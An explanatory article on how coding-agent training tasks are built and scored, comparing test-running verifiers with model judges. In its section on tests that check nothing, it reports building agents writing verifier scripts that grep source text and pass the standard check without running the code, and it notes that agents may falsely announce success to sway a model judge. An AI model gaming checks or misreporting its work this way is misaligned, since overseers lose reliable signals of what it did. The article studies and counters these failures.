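# Execution-based and execution-free verifiers for training software-engineering agents

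## How a code change becomes a task with a score

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run shell commands and edit code inside a software project, reading the output of each command before it chooses the next. Developers train such agents on tasks from real open-source projects, using a verifier to assess whether each attempted change fixes the problem. An execution-based verifier runs tests on the changed code. An execution-free verifier is a second model that reads the change, and often the whole record of how the agent arrived at it, and returns a score without running anything. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds under these names. The choice between them matters because training makes an agent better at whatever its verifier rewards, whether or not that is fixing bugs.

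### The parts of a task

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, users report bugs or request features in issues. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned merged pull requests into test tasks for language models, and most later collections use their method. They gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 11,407 candidates that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

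Each candidate supplies a repository snapshot, which is the code as it stood just before the pull request. The issue supplies the task description: its title and text, plus any comments from before the developer's first commit, because later comments might give the solution away. A script then splits the developer's change by file path. Edits to files with a word like "test" or "testing" in their path become the test patch, and the tests in those files are the hidden tests, which decide the score and which the agent never sees. All the other edits form the reference patch, also called the gold patch. (A patch is a text file that lists lines to add and lines to remove.)

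The missing part is a runtime, an installation with the right versions of Python and every library for this old version of the project to work. Jimenez and colleagues set up runtimes by hand for each release of each project, because one per task would have been too much work and one per project would have broken on older code. Today the runtime is usually a container, a package of software and settings that behaves the same on any machine. SWE-bench moved its scoring to Docker containers in June 2024.

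The snapshot, runtime, description and hidden tests together make an environment in which an agent can act and receive a score. The environment leaves out the reference patch, which is needed to check the task but not to score an attempt. The median SWE-bench task has a description of 140 words and a codebase of just under 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference patch changes about 15 of those lines, usually within one function.

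SWE-bench was built to evaluate models and could not be used to train them. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. The companion training set held 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes, but it had no runtimes and did not require that the developer had written tests, so a model could learn from it only by imitating finished patches. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2024) filled this gap with 2,438 executable training tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Pan, Wang and colleagues had extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, but most of the work went into building the runtimes, which took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 CPU core hours for just 11 of those projects. The finished containers take up 6 terabytes.

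### What the standard check establishes

Before adding a candidate task to the dataset, its builders run the hidden tests on the old code and again after applying the reference patch. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the patched code is a fail-to-pass test, which checks the behaviour requested in the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that existing behaviour still works. Tests that fail on the patched code don't count toward the score. The builders keep a candidate only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test and if installation and both test runs complete. In SWE-bench, this stage cut the 11,407 candidates to 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

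Scoring repeats the second test run with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. The attempt scores 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one pass-to-pass test scores 0.

The check covers only two of the unlimited number of possible patches. The reference patch must pass the tests, and the empty patch must fail them. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, this shows that the reward is attainable, but not whether every correct fix obtains it or whether only correct fixes do. They define a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the description states it and breaks no existing behaviour. Let $C$ be the set of correct patches for a task and $T$ the set of patches that pass its tests. A patch in $C$ but outside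 $T$ is a false rejection (a false negative, in most papers), and a patch in $T$ but outside $C$ is a false acceptance, or false positive.

False rejections happen because the developer wrote the tests to protect a particular fix against later breakage, knowing its function names and wording, while the agent sees only the issue. Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose first test run ended in import or attribute errors, a sign that the tests call something only the reference patch introduces. This filter doesn't catch tests that expect wording found only in the reference patch.

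OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a flawed task that gets through. A user reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` argument and asked whether he was missing something. To pass, a patch has to raise a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot see. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar task from moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services. The issue reports a missing error, and the hidden test checks for a particular error message. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved the task in none of eight attempts. After they added one sentence with the message to the description, it solved the task in seven of eight, so the coding itself had not been the obstacle. They call such a test a fair regression test but a wrong reward label, which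 seems right, since the test does the job its author wrote it for.

False acceptances happen when the tests don't cover the behavior a patch gets wrong. In a task from the data library pandas, the same model wrote a patch that passes every hidden test but ignores an argument called `into`. A short script exposed the fault.

### An invented example

Suppose a project has a function `parse_size` that converts text such as `'20 MB'` into a number of bytes. A user files an issue reporting that `parse_size('1.5 MB')` raises an error and asking that it return the number of bytes. The developer who fixes this also tidies up the handling of unknown units, so that `parse_size('3 XB')` now stops with the message "unknown unit 'XB'". The hidden tests check both the call from the issue and the exact message, even though the issue never mentions unknown units.

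The task passes the standard check because both tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. Four attempts are then submitted.

| Patch | What it does | Correct? | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handles decimals for every unit; its error message happens to match | Yes | Pass |
| B | Handles decimals for MB only, so `'1.5 GB'` still fails; its message happens to match | No | Pass: false acceptance |
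| C | Handles decimals for every unit; words the message differently | Yes | Fail: false rejection |
| D | Does not work, though the agent's record ends by announcing success | No | Fail |

The tests give the right result for A and D and the wrong one for B and C. One could dispute B, because the issue names only the MB case, but hardly anyone who reports that `'1.5 MB'` fails would accept `'1.5 GB'` failing. The announcement in patch D doesn't affect the tests, because they only run the code. An execution-free verifier reads the announcement and could be influenced by it.

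### What a verifier is for

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the agent's thoughts, its commands, the outputs it saw and the final patch. A verifier can be used to select trajectories for supervised training. A capable model attempts many tasks, the verifier picks out the successes, and a weaker model learns to imitate them. Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns each, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. After training, the Qwen model resolved 20.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 7.0%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers had screened. In the invented example, this procedure would keep A and B and discard C and D, so the weaker model would train on one half-finished fix and miss one good one.

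Training on trajectories that pass the tests can make a model worse. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful trajectories from the trained model itself to its training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suspect that the simple training method or the weak base model caused the drop, but did not determine which.

Verifiers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers up to December 2025, recommend test results as the main reward for resolving issues wherever tests are available, with learned scores in a supporting role. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek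 introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics. Older methods train a separate network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and takes their average reward as the yardstick. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \operatorname{mean}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}{\operatorname{std}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}$$

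where $R^i$ is 1 if the verifier passes the attempt and 0 if not. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If patches A to D form a group of four, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore pushes the model away from the correct patch C as strongly as from the useless patch D, and towards B as strongly as towards A. A single error can have a larger effect in a larger group. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, even when the pass is a false acceptance.

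If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. (Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that still applies.) Tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails therefore waste computing time. The model learns about tasks only from mixed groups, so a scoring error in one of them affects what it learns. Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas in which the issue asks for a deprecation warning but doesn't specify its text. All eight attempts added the warning. Two used the same sentence as the developers and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording, as patch C does.

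The remaining use of a verifier comes after training, when it chooses which of an agent's several attempts at a problem to submit. It can't use hidden tests for this, because in ordinary work nobody has written them yet, and on a benchmark consulting them would be cheating. It has to write its own tests or judge the attempts by reading them. Pan and colleagues trained an execution-free verifier for this purpose on trajectories that SWE-Gym's hidden tests had already sorted into successes and failures. A verifier trained this way can repeat the mistakes of an execution-based one even though it runs no tests.

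Two measures separate the agent's skill from the verifier's. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent resolves in a single attempt without a verifier, averaged over attempts. Best@K is the share resolved when a verifier picks one of K attempts. It cannot exceed Pass@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of the K attempts succeeds, and a verifier that picked at random would match Pass@1 on average. On SWE-bench Verified, Pan and colleagues' agent resolved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt and 32.0% when their verifier chose among 16. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half the improvement that perfect selection would have.

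All of these figures use hidden tests to decide which patches succeed, and averages can conceal the tests' errors. Two of the four invented patches pass the tests, which gives a pass@1 of 50%. Two of the four are also correct, so the figure is right. But half the labels behind it are wrong, because one incorrect patch passes and one correct patch fails. These errors cancel out in the average but not in training, where the model learns from each patch separately.

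## Building environments from commits, tests and reverse-generated descriptions

SWE-bench and SWE-Gym rely on pull requests that both resolve an issue and change the tests, and these are scarce. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests in about 145,000 GitHub repositories. About 8.6 million came with tests, but only 805,598 of those also linked to an issue. So about nine in ten pull requests with tests have no linked issue to serve as the task description.

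In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues tried to use this leftover material. They started from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history, and had a language model write the missing descriptions and, where necessary, the missing tests.

### From a commit to an environment

Jain and colleagues begin by searching GitHub for Python repositories with many commits. Most commits make poor tasks because they update documentation, reformat code or change too many things at once. The researchers keep a commit only if it touches at most five non-test files, edits at most 100 lines in them and produces a patch of at most 2,000 characters. It may add or edit at most three functions or classes of each kind and delete at most one. They also look for commits whose code and test changes concern the same thing, then use a language model to screen those that remain. These limits exclude large features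 and redesigns, so an agent trained on the collection practises small repairs.

A script then sets up the runtime. It reads the project's dependency files, lists several combinations of library versions and tries them in order until one works. For pandas, it tries Python 3.7 with NumPy 1.17, then Python 3.8 with NumPy 1.20, then Python 3.10 with NumPy 1.26. Jain and colleagues call this step semi-manual and hard to scale.

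Pipelines that build environments from commits run the developer's tests on the old and new code to find the fail-to-pass tests. If a commit has no tests, a model is given the reference patch and writes some. This makes more commits usable, but the model's tests will tend to check for whatever the patch does, including its mistakes.

Jain and colleagues call the last step back-translation: a model writes a description from the finished code. At first, they gave models only the code change, and the descriptions were often generic and missed the point of the change. They noticed that people who report bugs often include a failing example and the error it produced, so they added the failing tests, the test output before and after the change, and the assertion errors to the prompt, along with the commit message and the patch.

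The failing test helps because a patch shows which lines changed, but not which input used to fail or what the correct output would have been. For example, `parse_size`, the invented function from the previous section, turns text into a number of bytes. Given only the patch, a model might write that the function should "handle numeric values more robustly", but if it also has the failing test, it can write that `parse_size('1.5 MB')` raises an error and should return 1,500,000.

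The prompt instructs the model to describe the failing input and the expected behaviour, and to include a few lines of test code. The description must not name test functions or files, or reveal the solution. The second restriction is hard to follow, as a published example from Pillow, a Python image library, shows. The description explains that the thumbnail method calls `load()` before `draft()`, which makes `draft()` return nothing. A user would more likely have complained about slow thumbnails. This description gives an agent the cause before it opens a file, and the obvious fix to try is swapping the two calls.

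In another faulty example, from the web library aiohttp, the description says that a problem with route names appeared after the merge of a branch called 0.18, whose changes "were intended to allow" such names. The model seems to have taken this from the commit message and confused the code before the change with the code after it. An agent could still solve the task, because the description includes the failing call and the exact error, but it might waste time looking for a merge that its copy of the project does not contain.

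Jain and colleagues built 8,135 environments with this recipe, which they report is over 2.5 times as many as they could have collected from issues. They trained on the 4,578 whose repositories do not appear in SWE-bench.

### How much one comparison can carry

Jain and colleagues tested whether tasks with generated descriptions are as useful for training as tasks with real GitHub issues. They trained one model on 400 successful trajectories from tasks with real issues and another on 400 from tasks with generated descriptions. The first scored 28.0% pass@1 and the second 27.8%. They conclude that procedurally generated environments can be as useful for training as real ones.

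On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the difference between 28.0% and 27.8% is a single task. But a measurement of this size cannot detect a modest difference in either direction. The standard error of each score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

or two percentage points. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for their difference would run from roughly −5.4 to +5.8 points. It would be somewhat narrower in practice, since both models faced the same tasks, but training each model again with another random seed would add variation that the formula leaves out. Jain and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. What it does make unlikely is a large penalty for synthetic data, of ten points, say.

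It is also unclear what differed between the two sides. The main text describes a comparison of problem descriptions, but the results caption attributes the results to generated issues and generated tests together. If both differed, the experiment is a fairer test of the whole recipe, but the effect of the descriptions is harder to isolate.

The bigger limitation is that both models learned only from successful trajectories, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied. If a generated description was misleading or its tests were unfair, Claude would fail the task and that attempt would be left out of the training data. Because the comparison used 400 successes for each model, it also doesn't show how many tasks and attempts were needed to get them. Reinforcement learning would learn from the failures too, including the unfair ones, so the result is weak evidence about whether reverse-generated descriptions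 are safe for reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between collections don't settle the question either. With all 3,321 trajectories, Jain and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached 34.4%. In *MEnvAgent*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model of the same family and size on 3,872 trajectories from tasks with human-written issues and reached 54.6%. But the later trajectories came from a much stronger teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the agent software also differed, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to the human-written issues.

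### What happens when the description comes from the tests

The best argument for reverse generation is that it can make the description agree with the tests. Scale is a secondary benefit. A model that sees the tests can add to the description any requirements that are missing from the user's request. If the description of the `parse_size` task had quoted the message "unknown unit 'XB'", patch C's author would have used it and passed. The moto task from the previous section shows that this can happen with real code.

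R2E-Gym's prompt gets only part of this benefit. If several tests fail, it instructs the model to focus on the most informative one or on a representative subset. For `parse_size`, the model would probably choose the decimal test and leave out the error message, and patch C would fail as before. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a more thorough approach. The team regenerates the description even when a human-written one exists, and divides it into a problem statement based mainly on the reference patch, a list of requirements drawn mainly from the tests, and the names, data structures and compatibility constraints that a solution must respect. A further check removes tasks whose descriptions are still ambiguous or self-contradictory.

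Badertdinov and colleagues leave the issue unchanged and attach a list of the functions and classes that the tests call, with their signatures. They had found correct solutions that failed because the tests used names missing from the issue. In their comparison, clean tasks were far easier than tasks with a warning label for unstated names, fragile tests or dependence on outside web pages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts, against 4% of the labelled ones. The sample was small and a model assigned the labels, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many labelled tasks hardly measure coding.

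However, a description can agree with the tests simply because it requires less. Patch B, which handles decimals for MB only, is a false acceptance when measured against the user's issue. If a model writes the description from the one MB test and requires only decimal support for MB, Patch B meets the description and no longer counts as a false acceptance, even though the code is unchanged.

Mistakes in the tests also carry over into reverse-generated descriptions. Suppose the project's documentation defines 1 MB as 1,000,000 bytes, but the developer's test expects `parse_size('1.5 MB')` to return 1,572,864, which assumes 1 MB is 1,048,576 bytes. With an ordinary issue, an agent that follows the documentation fails the test, and someone investigating the failure can find the error. A reverse-generated description would state 1,572,864 as the requirement. An agent that followed it would pass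 the test, and nothing in the environment would reveal the error. The mistaken patch would even be correct under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which takes the description as given.

A generated description can also leak details that a user would not have known. Badertdinov and colleagues measured one form of this leakage. When a pull request has no issue, they have a model write the description from the pull request's text and the patch. They generated 509 descriptions this way for tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with carefully edited task statements, and had a model look for implementation details that the benchmark's own text does not contain. It found some leakage in 117 descriptions (23.0%) and an outright solution in 12 (2.4%). The share would presumably be higher if measured against ordinary issues, because SWE-bench Pro already lists requirements and interfaces, and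 details that appear there did not count as leakage. The audit covered descriptions made from patches, so it doesn't show how often descriptions made from tests reveal what the tests check.

The description has to reveal some details, such as an exact error message that the tests check for. But an agent that always trains on complete lists of requirements gets little practice at working out what a user with a two-sentence complaint wants. A sensible compromise is to use the human-written issue where there is one and add only the names and wording that the tests require. The developers of the open-weight model GLM-5 did something similar, keeping real issues and adding the requirements that a solution must meet to be consistent with the tests.

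### From thousands of tasks to hundreds of thousands

In 2026 several teams published much larger collections. Most were made possible by automating the runtime setup, which took Pan and colleagues about 200 hours of human work for 11 projects.

Badertdinov and colleagues set up environments with an agent that installs a project, runs its tests, reads the errors and tries again. It does this once per repository, and all tasks from that repository share the result. Model calls for 21,692 repositories cost about $1,900 at commercial prices, and building and checking the individual tasks also took 26,400 job-hours. In a trial on 103 tasks, the best configuration set up 27.1% correctly in one attempt and 62.7% within ten, while a fixed sequence of model calls set up 12.1% in one attempt. To save money, they allowed only one attempt per repository for the full collection, and setup failed for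 about four in five repositories.

Other teams raise the yield by reusing earlier work. Guo and colleagues look for a container that already works for a nearby version of the same project and have an agent adapt it. On Python projects with ten tasks each, this raised the share of tasks whose fixed code passed its tests from 40.5% to 59.0% and almost halved the time per task. The KwaiKAT team reports that a prepared base system, templates for each language and a library of successful installations together raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. The two teams used different repositories and defined success differently, so these percentages don't show which method is better.

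The largest collection of real changes is *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University. It started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million. For each one, a building agent prepares the runtime and writes a short shell script that serves as the verifier. The agent has two commands that switch the project between its old and fixed states, which it uses to test the script. It must revise the script if it doesn't fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code. On held-out pull requests, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

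| Collection | Tasks | Languages | Origin of the tests | Origin of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (2025) | 8,135 | Python | Developers; a model where a commit had none | A model, from the change and the failing tests |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go, Java, Rust, C, C++, C# and others | Developers, or the building agent | Issues for 717,122; pull request titles and texts for 90,571 |
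| Qwen3-Coder-Next, inserted bugs | about 800,000 | Nine or more | The projects' existing tests | A model |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | over 100,000 | 12 | Developers | A model, from the reference patch and the tests |
| SWE-rebench V2, main set | 32,079 | 20 | Developers | Issues |
| SWE-rebench V2, additional set | over 120,000 | From the same repositories | Developers | A model, from the pull request's text and patch |
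| MEnvAgent | 3,005 | 10 | Developers | Issues |
| GLM-5 | over 10,000 | Nine | Developers | Issues, with added requirements |

SWE-Universe only partly supports R2E-Gym's premise that human-written issues are too scarce. Nearly nine in ten SWE-Universe tasks have a real issue, and the collection is still about a hundred times the size of R2E-Gym. Extending the search to every common language and automating the runtimes produced several hundred thousand tasks with real issues. Reverse generation is still useful when projects don't link their changes to issues or when an issue is too vague to use.

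Artificial bugs need generated descriptions because no user ever reported them. SWE-smith (2025) is an early collection of such bugs, made by changing working Python projects so that existing tests failed. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers an open-weight coding model, describes extending the idea to more languages. The team took projects that already had working runtimes, including those from SWE-smith, and inserted bugs by fixed rules or by having a model rewrite the code. They kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed again once they reversed the change. A model then wrote a matching issue, and the team hid the test files that expose the bug from the agent. They used these tasks in addition to those they took from pull requests.

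Inserted bugs require little setup because any number of them can share one runtime, and their tests are real tests that predate the bug. However, they may not resemble the faults that developers actually introduce. Chen and colleagues argue that synthetic tasks lack the complexity and rare difficulties of real issues. This is plausible, but they do not test the claim, and they are promoting a collection of real issues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the Reflection Team, describes a variant with larger tasks. An agent removes a whole feature and its tests from a working project, and the model in training has to rebuild the feature. The team searches the container for remaining copies of the deleted code, since the model could paste one back instead.

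Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that this volume helps. They collected 500,000 successful trajectories from their environments and continued training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. The verifiers were therefore good enough to select useful training data, at least with an additional quality filter on the trajectories. The experiment had no comparison group with generated descriptions, so it does not answer the open question from R2E-Gym. Badertdinov and colleagues call their additional set a lower-confidence resource and did no reinforcement learning on either set.

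### Tests that check nothing

A building agent that writes its own verifier can produce one that fails on the old code and passes on the new, as the standard check requires, without testing the code's behavior. Suppose the developer replaced `int(` with `float(` in `parse_size`. The agent could write a script that passes if the source file contains the text `float(`. The script would meet the standard check, but it would reject a correct patch that uses Python's `Decimal` type and accept a patch that breaks the function but has `float(` in a comment.

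Chen and colleagues found their building agents writing scripts that inspected the source text instead of running the program. In one case, an agent checked a bug fix in a Scala project by using `grep` to search for certain code structures. They therefore added a detector, a language model that reads each script for signs of this. The detector runs inside the building loop, where a flagged script counts as a failed attempt and the agent has to write another. This keeps many tasks that a filter at the end would have discarded.

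They also measured how common such scripts are, using 320 pull requests in many languages:

| Building model | Passes the standard check | Also passes the detector | Share of apparent successes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.62% | 75.62% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.00% | 77.81% | 8.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' own model | 82.50% | 78.44% | 4.9% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.) Judged by the standard check alone, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been the best builder of the nine models in the trial, but it also had the most fakes of these three.

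The low figure for their own model warrants some caution because they trained it on environment-building attempts that had passed the detector, and the same model also serves as the detector in their pipeline. This training can teach a model either to test properly or to write fakes that the detector misses. The table doesn't show which happened, but a count of fakes by human readers would.

The Qwen3-Coder-Next team describe the same problem in their pull-request tasks and used the same remedy: they automatically filtered out non-functional verifiers and trained a dedicated model to build better environments. They cite Chen and colleagues' paper for details, so this is a second use of the same method, not an independent confirmation of it. Their tasks with inserted bugs avoid the problem because they use the projects' own tests as verifiers.

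A test that runs the code can still be a poor test. Chen and colleagues accept tests the agent wrote itself, provided they execute the program. One of their approved examples, for the font library glyphsLib, builds stand-in objects, runs the faulty code on them and checks that no exception occurs. A patch that suppressed the exception and returned nonsense might well pass such a check.

Good tests may never run, and a script's exit code doesn't reliably show whether they did. The code is a number that is zero if the last command ended without an error. A missing library produces an error before any test has started, and some test programs return zero when they find no tests. The KwaiKAT team therefore ignore exit codes and read the test program's structured output. They accept an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results on repeated runs.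 In C and C++, a patch to the source has no effect until the program is compiled again, so Badertdinov and colleagues have their agent add that step. Otherwise the tests would run on the old program. They also run every task three times and drop any whose results change, which removed 970 of 33,049 tasks.

Tasks that pass such filters can still be flawed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some have ambiguous descriptions, containers that don't fit the task or tests that don't match the description. They built a second judge to find these faults, and it agreed with human labels in 78.72% of cases.

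Reflection's team do more than read the script. Model judges first reject verifiers that suppress failures or replace behavioural tests with superficial checks. An agent then lists what the description requires before it sees the hidden tests, compares the list with them, and tries to write an incomplete or wrong solution that passes. This attack looks for wrong patches that an agent in training might find, which the standard check does not cover. Tasks that fail these checks do not enter the training pool.

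## The case for running tests

Supporters of execution-based verifiers can accept that many tests are poor and still argue for running them. A bug is a fault in how a program behaves, so running the program is the direct way to check whether a patch fixes it. An agent's confident explanation might raise a learned scorer's rating, but it can't change the result of a test. In the invented `parse_size` example, patch D fails even though its agent announced success.

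Anyone with the same container can also check the result by rerunning the tests, which give the same answer as long as they are stable. They can see which assertion failed and on which input. If a test is unfair, like the one in the moto task that expects an unstated error message, a developer can find and correct the unfair line, whereas a neural network's score has no such line to correct.

The value of running tests depends on the tests themselves. In training, the hidden tests are available, and in most collections the project's developers wrote them. In ordinary use, a model has to write the tests for a new issue. Results from one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other. The weaknesses that Jain and colleagues found in execution-based verifiers concern tests that models wrote.

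### Hidden tests as a training reward

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used hidden tests to train an open model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. In each training step, the tests scored 1,024 patches, from 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks. Each attempt could run to 200 turns.

Since group-relative training learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, the team first made 16 attempts at every task with an intermediate version of the model. They removed the tasks that every attempt passed and a random 90% of those that every attempt failed. Keeping a few of the failures makes sense because a task that the model solves in 2% of attempts has a 72% chance of showing no success in 16 attempts, but a 73% chance of showing at least one in 64. If the reward is a plain pass or fail, a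 single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about 7.9, so the model can learn a great deal from such a task, but training on it can also do a lot of harm if that success is a false acceptance.

The finished model resolved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but Yang and colleagues give no score from just before the execution-based stage, so this result doesn't show that the tests improved the model. In a separate stage, on tasks that mostly had no containers, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the patches, and the score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. Their report is good evidence that execution-based training is practical with a thousand attempts per step, but only weakly supports any estimate of how much it improves the model.

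*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer measurement. The researchers trained a Qwen coding model of about the same size on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 270. After a first round of imitation training, it resolved 35.2% of the test issues in one attempt. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only patches that passed the hidden tests raised this to 39.6%, a gain of about 12 issues. The test issues were kept out of training, but the researchers had already used all 270 in preliminary experiments with the untrained model while designing the method.

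### Choosing among attempts with generated tests

For new issues, Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write the missing tests. This testing agent is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the same job. It writes a script of ten tests that cover different inputs and edge cases, and it can explore the project, read the existing tests and run its own before it finishes.

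The verifier scores the candidate patches in two steps. A regression filter runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps only the patches with the highest score. The verifier then runs the ten generated tests, and a surviving patch scores one point for each test it passes. A patch that the filter removed scores zero. For patch $P_k$ among $K$ candidates, with generated tests $t_1$ to $t_{10}$, the score is

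$$s_k = \mathbf{1}\left[R_k = \max_j R_j\right] \times \sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{Pass}(P_k, t_i)$$

where $R_k$ is the patch's score on the existing tests. The first factor is 1 if no other candidate has a higher score on them and 0 if one does, and $\operatorname{Pass}$ is 1 if the patch passes a generated test and 0 if it fails. The filter only compares the candidates with each other, so if they all break the same existing test, they all survive.

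Suppose `parse_size` has 20 existing tests. Patches A, B and C pass all of them, and D fails one. The testing agent reads the issue, which asks for `'1.5 MB'` to work and doesn't mention unknown units. It writes four tests with whole numbers such as `'20 MB'`, four with decimal MB values, one with `'1.5 GB'`, and one with a bug that makes it fail on every patch.

| Patch | Existing tests passed (of 20) | Whole numbers (4) | Decimal MB (4) | Decimal GB (1) | Faulty test (1) | Score |
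|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B, decimals for MB only | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C, correct with other wording | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| D, does not work | 19 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

A and C tie for first place, which is the right result. C failed the hidden tests over the wording of an error message, which the testing agent never saw and so could not require. On a benchmark, choosing C would still count as a failure. But A and C beat B by only one test. If the agent had written a fifth MB test instead of the GB one, A, B and C would all have scored 9, and a random choice among them would be wrong a third of the time. If it had misread the issue as a request about MB only and tested that `'1.5 GB'` still raises an error, B would have won by 9 points to 8.

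### How well generated tests separate patches

Jain and colleagues measured how often these things happen on part of SWE-bench Verified. They compared tests from their own agent, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without exploring the project. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Like the four whole-number tests above, many tests passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the reference patch, usually because the tests had errors.

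The 20% figure is partly due to a strict definition. Under the paper's formula, a test separates the patches only if at least one correct patch passes and every incorrect patch fails, or the other way round. A test that rejects nine incorrect patches but passes a tenth doesn't count, even though it would help with the ranking. The strictness is reasonable for a verifier that has to pick a single winner, because the incorrect patch that passes is also the one most likely to tie with a correct patch.

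A toxic test is one that some incorrect patch passes and every correct patch fails, like the test that expects `'1.5 GB'` to still raise an error. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a few problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests. Even that share can decide how the patches are ranked when most of the other tests give every patch the same result.

With 26 attempts per issue, the execution-based verifier levelled off at a Best@26 of 43.7%. The agent alone resolved 34.4% of issues with one attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%, so the verifier achieved just under a third of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

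Newer models write better tests, but these tests still misjudge many patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and ran model-written tests on all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59.3% of tasks. On average, they rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected slightly fewer wrong patches (85.9%) and accepted more correct ones (66.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly for only 9.2% of tasks, the best result of the 12 systems in the trial.

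That last figure makes the tests look worse than they are. Each task has about 133 patches on average, and a task fails if even one verdict is wrong. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose bugs most of their models could easily reproduce. Losing half of the correct patches also matters less when choosing one patch among many, since only one correct patch has to remain.

The official tests also supply the labels in this benchmark, so some of the "wrong" verdicts are open to dispute. In one task, from the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't check the order of network addresses, which the official tests do. It also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. The issue specifies neither behaviour.

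Patches that pass generated tests can still fail hidden ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge repairs, lists counts for two sets of patches that had passed generated tests. In one set, 50 of 229 patches (22%) failed the hidden tests, and in the other, 58 of 176 (33%) did.

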